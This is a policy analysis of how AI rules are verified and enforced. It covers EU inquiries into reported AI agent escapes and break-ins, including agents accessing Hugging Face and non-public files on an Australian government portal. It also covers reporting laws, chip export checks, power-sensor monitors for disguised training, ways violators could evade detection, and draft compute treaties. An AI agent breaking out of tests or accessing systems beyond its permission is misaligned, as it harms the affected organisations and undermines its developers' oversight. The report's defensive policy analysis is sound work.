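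On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

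Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. At that point, the Commission had officially only requested information.

| Step | EU inquiry into the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Start of activity | 9 July 2026 |
| First warning | July 2026, publicly |
| Request for access | Requests for information by mid-October and on 6 November; no known request for access to a model |
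| Access | None known |
| Formal finding | None by early December 2026 |
| Enforcement | None by early December 2026 |

Almost five months after the first warning, the Commission was still at the step before an evaluation. Some of the delay is because it had no powers in July, and limited staff may account for more of it. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

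The companies also have a serious legal defence, because both sets of break-ins began in tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although not tests under real-world conditions (Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*). A Commission official answered that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Bloomberg's sources suggest a different argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

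The second argument looks stronger where the model is already on sale, because Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as use. For a model that never reached the market, the companies have the better case. Under the official's reading, the Act would also apply only after a model had escaped, so it could not prevent the escape.

### Reporting in California and New York

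American state laws let authorities do much less with a report. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both use a compute threshold ten times the EU's and impose their main duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
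| Deadline for reporting an incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours from determining that it occurred |
| Compulsory outside audit | No general audit, but outside experts must test very capable models | No | No |
| Official power to test a model | Yes | No | No |
| Official power to enter premises | None in the rules on evaluations | No | No |

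In California, developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and large developers also send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law gives the office no right to check these documents against the model. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but would have to build the case from documents, witnesses and legally protected whistleblowers. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive reports, and repeated violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million.

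California's definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts only if it undermines the developer's controls in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. If a model broke into a company and copied its files without hurting anyone, the incident might not be reportable. A narrow definition reduces false alarms, but it also excludes near misses that could help an authority learn how often controls fail.

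There is no comparable federal duty to report. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, along with their safety tests and how they secured the model weights. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which permits inspections of company premises, but the order required only reports. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized its proposed rule on regular reporting.

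### Checks on exported chips

Export law is closer to nuclear safeguards because officials physically visit the goods. The United States requires a licence to send its most advanced AI chips to China and several other destinations. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that issues the licences, can make an end-use check before a shipment to see whether the buyer is genuine, or afterwards to see whether the chips are at the location named in the licence. The bureau can make either check without proof of diversion, the export-law term for sending goods on to a forbidden user or country.

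American officials cannot enter a foreign data centre unless the host government lets them. Under a policy of October 2022, if the host government prevents a check for 60 days, the US Bureau of Industry and Security begins to place the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes exports to that buyer harder. After another 60 days without a check, the bureau begins to move the buyer to the Entity List. It usually refuses licences for exports to buyers on that list.

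Under the policy, as under article 19 of the IAEA's model agreement, a failure to verify is enough for a penalty, but the policy sets a deadline and requires no vote. An innocent company can therefore lose its supply of chips because of a dispute between two governments, so C is higher for such a company than in an ordinary inspection.

An end-use check also goes out of date quickly, because a buyer can show inspectors 1,000 chips and ship them abroad the next day. A smuggler who buys through a shell company will not appear on any list of places to check. Inspectors cannot tell from a visit what the chips have computed, and a check would miss computing power rented over the internet, because renting moves no chips.

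The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, addressed two of these gaps by proposing that exported chips carry a means of verifying their location and that exporters promptly report credible information that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. Existing rules direct exporters to look for red flags and forbid sales they know to be illegal, but reporting a suspected violation is mostly voluntary. A seller that reports a customer loses the business and invites questions about its own checks, so a voluntary system will tend to miss cases where the seller was careless.

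Location reports would cut the detection lag, because a chip in the wrong country would raise an alarm without a visit. They would also raise false alarms whenever a network fault or a legitimate move looked like diversion. If the bureau had to send an officer to check each alarm, its small staff would limit how many it could investigate.

### What follows from crossing a compute threshold

Authorities use a compute threshold to decide which developers to monitor. This takes little effort because developers can calculate their compute in advance and compute correlates with capability. But training a large model is legal, so crossing the threshold is almost no evidence that a company has broken a rule.

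Suppose that 40 developers train models above a threshold and four of them neglect their safety duties, a base rate of 10%. If all 40 notify the authority, the probability that a given developer is in violation is still 10%, because compliant developers notify as readily as the others. A threshold can concentrate inspections on a group with more at stake, which raises L in the decision rule, but it leaves p unchanged.

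A missing notification is much better evidence. Suppose an authority estimates from a company's chip purchases and electricity use that it has trained a model above the threshold, but the company has not declared one. If such a mismatch appears for 60% of companies that hide a model and 6% of innocent ones, which may use their chips to serve customers instead of to train, it multiplies the odds of a violation by ten. With a base rate of 2%, the probability of a violation rises to 17%. Under the costs in the first example of the decision rule, that would justify an inspection but not enforcement. How accurate such estimates can be is a technical question about detecting hidden computing.

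A compute threshold becomes less effective at identifying dangerous models as training them takes less computation. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, three times the EU threshold, would take 10²⁵ next year and about 3 × 10²⁴ the year after. By then a developer could build an equally dangerous model without notifying anyone. Even today's model falls below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the American state laws. A finished model also becomes more capable when it uses more computation to work longer on each answer, and that computation doesn't count as training.

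The same progress also leads to more notifications about models that pose little risk, because as chips get cheaper, more developers can afford to train with 10²⁵ FLOP, including some whose models are well behind the leaders. Raising the threshold would remove these notifications but miss more of the efficient models. Lowering it would catch more efficient models but add notifications about low-risk ones, so any fixed threshold will eventually produce at least one of these errors.

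The EU addresses this problem by letting the Commission designate a model by criteria other than computation, on its own initiative or after an alert from the panel. This is the most useful function of the qualified alert, because a developer below the compute threshold has no duty to report itself. But somebody first has to notice what the model can do, and that may not happen until after its release. The problem is worse under the two state laws because they also have a revenue condition, so a small company with an efficient and dangerous model would escape most duties on both compute and revenue grounds.

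### The 84 days before Australia was told

How well a deadline for reporting incidents works depends on which event starts it. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Depending on the date in August, 44 to 74 of those days passed before OpenAI found out, and the remaining 10 to 40 passed afterward.

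Perhaps none of the laws above applied to this case. The portal was not in the EU, New York's law had not taken effect, and California's covers few incidents without deaths or injuries. But their reporting deadlines can still be tested on the case. The five-day deadline in the table comes from the EU's voluntary code, which sets it for serious cybersecurity breaches.

| Deadline, counted from discovery | Latest report if discovered on 1 August | Latest report if discovered on 31 August | Days saved |
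|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September | 7 to 37 |
| 5 days | 6 August | 5 September | 5 to 35 |
| 15 days | 16 August | 15 September | 0 to 25 |

Even under the 72-hour deadline, officials in Canberra could not have learned of the incident before 4 August, 47 days after the agent opened the files. If the discovery was late, OpenAI reported it within ten days, so the 15-day deadline would not have changed anything.

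California's 15-day deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, while New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when it determines that one has occurred. New York's deadline can therefore allow more time. A company that investigated a suspicious log for two weeks before determining that an incident had occurred would have 17 days from finding the log to report it in New York, but only 15 in California if finding the log counts as discovering the incident.

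The 44 to 74 days before discovery made up most of the delay, and only better monitoring could have shortened them. Virkkunen told ECO's reporter and others in November that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Anthropic's disclosure supports her claim. According to Hardwareluxx, the company found its three break-ins by reviewing more than 140,000 past test runs, apparently because of the Hugging Face incident. The records already existed, but nobody had searched them for break-ins.

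Suppose a developer had to review its agents' outside connections every week. If the review had caught the Australian access, the company would have known within seven days. With a 72-hour reporting deadline, the government would have known within ten. The review would not catch everything, and even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 140 false alarms in 140,000 runs, compared with three real incidents, but a large company could check that many.

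Without a duty to review logs, a deadline that runs from discovery also discourages companies from looking for incidents, since finding one brings a deadline, bad publicity and perhaps a fine. Legislators could correct this by running the deadline from the date when a reasonably careful developer would have found the incident. But lawyers would argue over that date, so a fixed duty to review logs would be easier to enforce.

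## Detecting hidden or prohibited computing: what the error rates allow

A developer that deliberately breaks a compute rule will not report itself, so inspectors need other ways to find the violation. The developer could use an undeclared data centre or hide prohibited work among permitted work in a declared one. Satellite pictures, electricity records and informants can help inspectors find an undeclared data centre. Inspectors need sensors close to the chips to notice prohibited work in a declared one. Researchers have measured error rates for both tasks, but only in small tests.

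### Signs of an undeclared data centre

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which has to leave the building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which presents a public catalogue of large sites, names cooling equipment as a key feature for finding them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out how this sign weakens as a site shrinks. They measure size in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

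| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Data centres worldwide with at least this power | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | No estimate; at most 30,000 | 290 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 | 8 years |

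The last column assumes that the chips run at 40% of their top speed, as in the EU example. The counts come from an earlier study that gave 335 to 1,325 as a 70% confidence interval and probably missed some Chinese sites. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of data centres above 10 MW at about 500.

A site with 10,000 chips fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres. An array of cooling towers beside such a small building looks odd, because only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have any, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 100 chips fits into a shipping container and has nothing unusual on the outside.

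The evidence that satellites can find the larger sites comes from a single test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program for recognising data centres in satellite pictures. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every sampled facility above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The sample was small, so this result doesn't show that the classifier would find every site above 10 MW. If a classifier finds 20 sites out of 20, for example, its true detection probability could still be as low as 86%, because a classifier with that probability would find all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The test also doesn't show where detection starts to fail, since the sample had no site between 3.2 and 10 MW.

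Recognising a data centre in a satellite image is also easier than searching a whole country for one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite images as poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch and focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Searching a country the size of Egypt, about a million square kilometres, once would therefore cost at least $15 million, which a government could afford but most researchers could not.

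Aerial and satellite pictures work much better at known sites. In 2024, xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, but an aerial survey showed 35 by April 2025. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite picture from October 2025 showed 12. The location of Colossus was already known, and its turbines stand outdoors, where anyone with an aircraft can count them.

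Inspectors can also look for data centres in electricity records, because a data centre's demand is high and nearly constant day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with an estimated 10,275 MW between them, an average of 75 MW each. Inspectors also need the electricity company's cooperation, and a site that generates its own power won't appear in the company's records.

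Sales records show who bought the chips, but not necessarily where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips (78%) to their owners, but its catalogue of large sites gives the location of only 15%. They expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million and leave about a million unexplained, which would be enough for 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

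Epoch AI's catalogue also depends on publicity, because it finds sites through company announcements, news, social media and other databases. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that it will miss obscure sites and that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to significant computing capacity. A government with a secret site would try to prevent such publicity.

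People who work on a secret project may reveal it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each of them independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With a team of 30, it would be 26%. A government can choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, which makes every member less likely to report, and automation may reduce the number of people needed. Baker and colleagues suggest sending employees on regular visits to an office that the inspectors control, so that a visit would not identify anyone as an informant. Routine visits, like the yearly inspection quotas in the missile treaties, allow contact with inspectors without implying an accusation.

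### One violator among 1,000 candidates

Suppose that a first search has narrowed a country's buildings down to 1,000 candidates, one of which is an undeclared AI data centre. A closer look at satellite pictures has a detection probability of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will flag about ten innocent sites, and nine times out of ten it will also flag the real one. The probability that a flagged site is the violator is

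0.90 / (0.90 + 999 × 0.01) ≈ 8%.

A classifier's score can't replace this calculation. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains that most readers interpret a label such as "98% AI-generated" as the probability that an AI wrote an essay, but that probability also depends on the base rate.

If electricity records are a second source, and they flag 80% of real AI data centres and 5% of innocent sites, inspectors could act only when both sources flag a site, or whenever either one does.

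| Rule for raising an alarm | Chance of flagging the violator | Innocent sites flagged | Probability that a flagged site is the violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures alone | 90% | 10 | 8% |
| Both sources, with independent errors | 72% | 0.5 | 59% |
| Both sources, with partly shared errors | 72% | 5 | 13% |
| Either source, with independent errors | 98% | 59 | 2% |

With the figures from the first example of the decision rule, an inspection is worthwhile when the probability of a violation is above about 9%, and enforcement is worthwhile when it is above 67%. The pictures alone fall just short of justifying an inspection. Two independent sources easily justify an inspection but not enforcement, and they miss the violator more often than the pictures do.

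The third row covers the case where electricity records also flag half of the innocent sites that looked suspicious in the pictures. Koopmanschap and Barten treat pictures and power data as independent, but this overlap is realistic. A cryptocurrency mine uses a lot of electricity all day and therefore needs strong cooling, so both sources could easily flag it. Chip sales records or an informant would be a better second source, because there is no particular reason for an innocent mine with large fans to appear in either.

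Ten false alarms may still be acceptable. If finding a hidden data centre avoided a loss of 20 instead of 10, the threshold for inspection would fall to 1/21, or about 5%, and inspectors should visit every site flagged in the pictures. Searching for smaller sites would make this harder because, with 30,000 candidates and the same 1% false-alarm rate, inspectors would have about 300 innocent sites to visit.

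### Listening to one chip

In a declared data centre, inspectors know where the chips are but not what they are being used for. The same chip can train a new model or run a finished one to answer customers (inference). One way to tell the two apart is to train a classifier on examples of both. Two teams did this in 2026 and reached accuracies of 97% and 98%, but detection rates fell to between 43% and 88% for some disguises that the classifiers had not been trained on. One of the teams raised the rate back to at least 98% by adding another test.

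Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried another method, which needs no examples of prohibited work. Kimpson recorded the permitted work, then looked for anything unlike it. To hide training, an operator then has to make it resemble the declared work, which is harder than making it look unlike ordinary training.

The experiment used one Nvidia H200 chip and a small language model of 168 million parameters. A coil clamped around the chip's supply cable recorded 23.4 hours of current. The permitted activities were reading prompts, generating answers and standing idle. Kimpson also recorded training, both undisguised and disguised in five different ways.

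His software cut the recordings into five-second windows and scored each by how much it differed from the permitted work. It flagged windows that scored above a threshold, which he set so that 5% of the windows in a separate recording of permitted work would exceed it. On the test day, the false-alarm rate per window was lower, at 0.6% while the chip generated answers and 0.1% while it was idle. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the windows with disguised training.

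An alarm started when 3 of 5 consecutive windows were flagged and ended after 5 unflagged windows in a row. Under this rule, the monitor detected all 188 hidden training episodes, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. For episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3 seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began, so those 47 are weaker evidence that the monitor responds to each episode separately.

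The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but nearly all of that time was idle. Only about 28 minutes were spent generating answers. There were no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but such a short test can't rule out a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour, which would be about 150 a day from a single chip.

Even the lower rate becomes a problem in a large data centre. If each of 10,000 idle chips raised one false alarm every 8.35 hours, as in the test, inspectors would get about 1,200 an hour. To limit false alarms to one a day, the rate would have to fall to one per 240,000 chip-hours. Demonstrating such a rate with 95% confidence would take about 720,000 chip-hours without a false alarm, or three days with 10,000 chips.

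Inspectors could also combine the chips' alarms, because training a large model occupies many chips at once. If each chip doing permitted work spends 0.1% of its time in alarm, about 10 out of 10,000 would be in alarm at any moment. If their errors were independent, 100 at once would almost never happen by chance. But a software update might change the current in every chip at about the same time and set off many false alarms together. The experiment involved only one chip, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

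### Why repeated windows may add little

Requiring 3 flagged windows out of 5 is meant to filter out brief disturbances. If each innocent window has a 5% chance of being flagged and the errors are independent, the chance of at least three flags in five windows is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

This is about 43 times lower than the rate for a single window. But if the errors always occur together, either all five windows are flagged or none is, and the false-alarm rate stays at 5%. Even partial correlation removes most of the benefit. If half of the flags come from disturbances that affect all five windows, the rate is about 2.5%, roughly 20 times the rate for independent errors.

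Kimpson's monitor starts a new five-second window every second, so the windows are not independent. Neighbouring windows share four seconds of the recording, and a disturbance within one second can appear in five windows in a row. Across all his recordings of the chip generating answers, the software wrongly flagged 5 of 850 non-overlapping windows, and each of the five was the first window of its recording. A chip that often stops and restarts might therefore raise many more false alarms than one that runs steadily.

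Plutonium balances that share a badly calibrated instrument have the same weakness. The 3-of-5 rule may still be useful against short, random noise, but its false-alarm rate has to be measured on working chips, because multiplying the error rates of single windows would give far too low a figure.

### When the reference recordings are wrong

The method depends on recordings of permitted work, called the reference. If the reference lacks some permitted activity, the monitor flags that activity as suspicious. When Kimpson left recordings of the idle chip out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time on the test day. Such a monitor is useless, but inspectors would notice the problem immediately.

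Other mistakes are harder to notice. If prohibited work gets into the reference, the monitor may later fail to flag such work. An unintentional mistake in setting the alarm threshold can have the same effect. In one test of such a mistake, the monitor missed all 188 episodes of prohibited work and raised no alarms during permitted work. A lack of alarms is therefore weak evidence that an operator is complying unless inspectors have checked that the monitor still works.

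Inspectors can check the monitor by running known training on the chip. The working monitor flagged all of this training, while the one that had missed every episode flagged only 0.17%. But open training is a fairly easy test. Kimpson found that a damaged monitor could pass it and still miss disguised training, so inspectors need test cases that more closely resemble the permitted work. They also need to watch the reference being recorded and spread the recording over several days. In a rough check, monitoring with references made from a few minutes of a single day's work flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

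Even a correct alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip did calculations that had nothing to do with AI, and a higher score didn't indicate that training was more likely. A customer who ran an undeclared weather simulation would set it off too. The detection lag is only three seconds, but the proof lag runs from the alarm until someone establishes what the chip was computing.

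### Laboratory results and a state that conceals

None of these tests involved a government that was trying to defeat the sensors. Kimpson did not adapt his disguises to his monitor, and he assumed that the operator could not touch the coil. A state could study the published method and practise against its own copy of the monitor, so inspectors can't count on the kind of ignorance that led North Korea to allow swipes in 1992.

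Koopmanschap and Barten expect most sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents to be detectable if they are not deliberately concealed. They cannot rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 going undetected, although they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They acknowledge that their estimates for concealment are very uncertain, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones.

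As with the inspections in Iraq, an empty search proves little if the detection probability is low. For a country with a 20% chance of having a hidden data centre, an empty result lowers that chance to about 1% if the search would find 95% of such sites, but only to 15% if concealment cuts the detection probability to 30%. A government that reports finding nothing therefore needs to say how likely the search was to find a deliberately concealed site.

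### The easiest way to cheat

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must check that declared work is what the chips ran, that this work obeys the rules, that known data centres have no undeclared uses, and that there are no hidden data centres. A violator has to get past only one of these checks and will probably choose the easiest. If the detection probabilities are 95%, 95%, 90% and 30%, the average is 78%, but a violator who builds a hidden data centre has only a 30% chance of being caught. Better sensors in declared data centres could raise the probability of detecting undeclared uses there from 90% to 99% without making this violator any more likely to be caught.

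They propose strengthening each task with six layers of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A layer can be weak at a task if another layer covers it. Two independent layers that each detect 30% of hidden data centres detect 51% together, and three detect 66%. The task with the weakest combined coverage limits the whole system, and it may not be the task with the weakest single layer.

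Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent, but whistleblowers, interviews and many intelligence sources all depend on people who know about the violation. A small and loyal team weakens all three. Some of the devices needed for the technical layers do not exist yet, and others have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and methods for sorting workloads into training and inference as supplements to the six layers, because a determined violator can get around them or because they cannot complete any of the four tasks. These supplements can still force a violator to take precautions that involve more suppliers and workers, any of whom might talk.

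Of the four tasks, finding hidden data centres seems the weakest. Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to fail first as training comes to need fewer chips, because inspectors can monitor a known chip at a site of any size. They do not conclude that research should concentrate on better searches, because progress may be easier elsewhere. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, they would need to search only for chips made before the tracking began. Those chips would gradually wear out or fall behind newer ones, though more efficient training methods could keep them dangerous for some time.

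### What to do with an ambiguous finding

Most alarms from such a system would be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues propose a series of responses, each more burdensome for the accused than the last, and leave open which institution would order them. The first is a request for clarification, which might reveal that a customer had run an undeclared simulation. If the answer is unconvincing, inspectors would conduct more interviews at that site or with that team and examine larger samples of its work. This would be too expensive to do everywhere, but it adds evidence where the probability of a violation is already above the base rate.

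After that, inspectors could ask to see more than the rules normally allow. For example, an automatic test that protects trade secrets might report only whether a model complies. Inspectors could then ask for a more detailed result, and eventually for the developer's code. The harm to an innocent company, C in the decision rule, rises sharply at this stage because a stolen training method is valuable to competitors and the leak can't be undone.

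In an emergency, inspectors could demand that some or all of the declared chips be switched off during the investigation. Unlike the earlier steps, a pause keeps the suspected training run from progressing while the two sides argue. In nuclear disputes a state can gain time by delaying inspectors, but during a pause delay costs the operator money. At $2 an hour per chip, the price in one of Baker and colleagues' calculations, pausing 10,000 chips would cost about $3.4 million a week. The harm would be greater if hospitals or other customers relied on the chips, and a rival could make false accusations to slow a competitor down. A pause also would not stop chips in a hidden data centre.

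The last proposal is to respond to ambiguous violations with a partial penalty, or with a full one imposed with some probability. It is meant to stop a party from committing many small violations that each look like an error, much as an operator can divert plutonium in amounts that pass for measurement error. A smaller penalty does not by itself justify acting on weaker evidence. If it does a tenth of the harm to an innocent party and also prevents only a tenth of the loss, C and L shrink together and the threshold C/(C + L) stays at 67%. A partial penalty needs less evidence only if it reduces the harm by a larger proportion than it reduces the deterrent effect. In the example, an authority that imposed a partial penalty on every site flagged by satellite pictures alone would punish about eleven innocent operators for each violator.

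## Draft international compute agreements: proposed triggers and the time to proof

International rules for acting on a compute alarm exist only in drafts. They differ most over who may order an inspection. A council led by two governments could order one, each government could decide for itself, or a rule could trigger one automatically.

### A ban on large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks such a system would probably kill everyone if companies built it soon.

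The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Companies have already trained models above the limit, such as the Chinese DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To make the limits enforceable, the draft bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. In 2025, that many chips cost about $500,000.

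The chip limit works better for the ban than for the approval rule. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP but almost five years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore evade the approval rule within a month, but could not break the ban in any useful time.

The chip limit also shortens the time to proof. A cluster of 1,000 chips in an undeclared warehouse is a violation whatever the chips have computed, so inspectors only have to get in and count them. If the rule covered only training, they would have to reconstruct what the chips had done.

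Coalition states would use supply-chain records, mandatory reports, intelligence, power data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections to look for such warehouses. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. If a challenge inspection needed the consent of both, either could block one on its own territory. The voting rule therefore matters even more here than in the test-ban and chemical-weapons treaties, which have much larger councils.

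In monitored facilities, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The institute's draft treaty text adds that if the inspectorate concludes that its methods cannot give sufficient assurance about some chips, the operator must power them off, and inspectors verify that they stay off. A failure to verify is enough to trigger action, as under article 19 of the IAEA's model agreement, but here the consequence is immediate and applies directly to those chips.

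The Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes enforcement for serious cases that ranges from sanctions to destroying a country's AI infrastructure. It expects leaders who fear extinction to put the burden of proof on the suspect and to threaten any state that can't convince them it is complying. Iraq in 2003 shows the danger of this approach, because a government that has already decided what to believe is hard to convince.

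Under the decision rule, the threshold for a strike stays high as long as milder steps are available, even for someone who considers superintelligence an existential threat. L is the loss that a particular step avoids, and C is the harm from attacking an innocent party. If an inspection or a power-off would stop most violations, a strike avoids only the loss from the few that remain, and its C may include a war between nuclear powers. The rule seems to support the institute if L is taken to be the entire loss from a covert project. If that loss is a thousand times C, an attack is worthwhile at a probability of about 0.1%, and almost any rumour would be enough.

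Some chips would escape. The institute's author guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents and thinks the number would probably be too low to be a major concern, though he admits that this is hard to predict. The guess covers two very different situations:

| Hidden chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (the ban) | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 58 days |

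With 10,000 chips, a violator could break the ban over a long weekend but couldn't come close to completing a very large training run. With 500,000, he could complete a run a thousand times the limit in two months, which is less time than it took to get proof in most nuclear cases. The paper's optimism is therefore reasonable only towards the lower end of its range of chip counts. The paper also notes that chips burn out with use, so a hidden stock should shrink over time.

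The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable or make compliance with the draft harder to verify, but this part is much less developed. The institute concedes that it has no precise definition of restricted research and no settled way to check for it. Counting chips helps little, because in an early study the institute cites, about two-thirds of recent innovations in AI methods needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide.

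One of its ideas is a list of approved techniques. Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP would hand over the code, and software would check whether it used only listed methods. An unapproved method would count as evidence of restricted research. This comes close to an automatic trigger. It would raise false alarms over harmless new methods, but it would also make forbidden methods much harder to test at scale on monitored chips.

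### Plan A and the chips that go missing

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends Plan A. Under this plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, make all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan has no global regulator. Rodriguez and Cox summarise it as each country regulating its own companies while every country can verify what the others do.

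In the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, verification starts with the chip makers. The two governments would tell them to sell only to licensed customers, and both would send auditors and inspectors to watch. Investigators would trace older chips through the makers' customer records. The AI Futures Project expects the investigators to find 98.5% of existing chips.

Even 1.5% would be a lot of compute. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so that share would be 3 million.

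The project has therefore estimated how much compute a covert Chinese effort could obtain by the start of the deal, before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and America's countermeasures are competent.

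With 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide, the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The paper's median estimate for a covert project is about 1.5 million before allowing for detection, and one branch of the scenario assumes 500,000. If about half the world's chips are used for AI research, as in the scenario, the open projects in that branch have some 200 times as much computing power as the hidden one. The paper presents this gap as the main reason a covert project would progress slowly.

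The gap matters less if the covert project can copy good ideas. Under Plan A it could, since all research is public. The plan therefore slows the discovery of better algorithms and lets progress come mainly from additional chips, which a covert project can't copy. In a follow-up on open questions in *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) notes that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The interval is best read as an organised judgement, since nobody has tried to hide chips from a regime like this.

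The closest real case is chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 in violation of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations provide evidence for nearly 300,000, less than half the median. Smugglers have thus already moved a quantity within Plan A's range. However, the investigators had far weaker powers than they would have under Plan A, and a smuggled chip in an ordinary commercial data centre would be easy to find once its owner had to declare it.

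Plan A estimates how much China could hide before the evidence became unambiguous. Ambiguous evidence would probably come earlier, for instance when a shipment of chips failed to reach its customer. If "unambiguous" means a probability of 99%, the decision rule justifies waiting for it only when acting on an innocent party does 99 times as much harm as acting on a guilty one prevents. That could be true of bombing a data centre, but not of inspecting a warehouse, at least for anyone who fears a covert superintelligence project. The United States would do better to inspect on weak evidence and reserve the 99% standard for force. China could then probably hide less than Plan A estimates.

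This is harder because the diversion begins a year before the deal, when the United States has no right to inspect. At that stage, it could only save evidence for later. For that evidence to be useful, the deal would have to require each country to declare its past chip purchases and allow inspections into events before the deal took effect. The IAEA did something similar when it checked North Korea's first declaration against samples of older waste.

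Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares Plan A's picture of world leaders suddenly cooperating to a fairy tale and calls some of its measures against cheating "pretty far-out". The project itself says it recommends the plan but does not expect it to happen.

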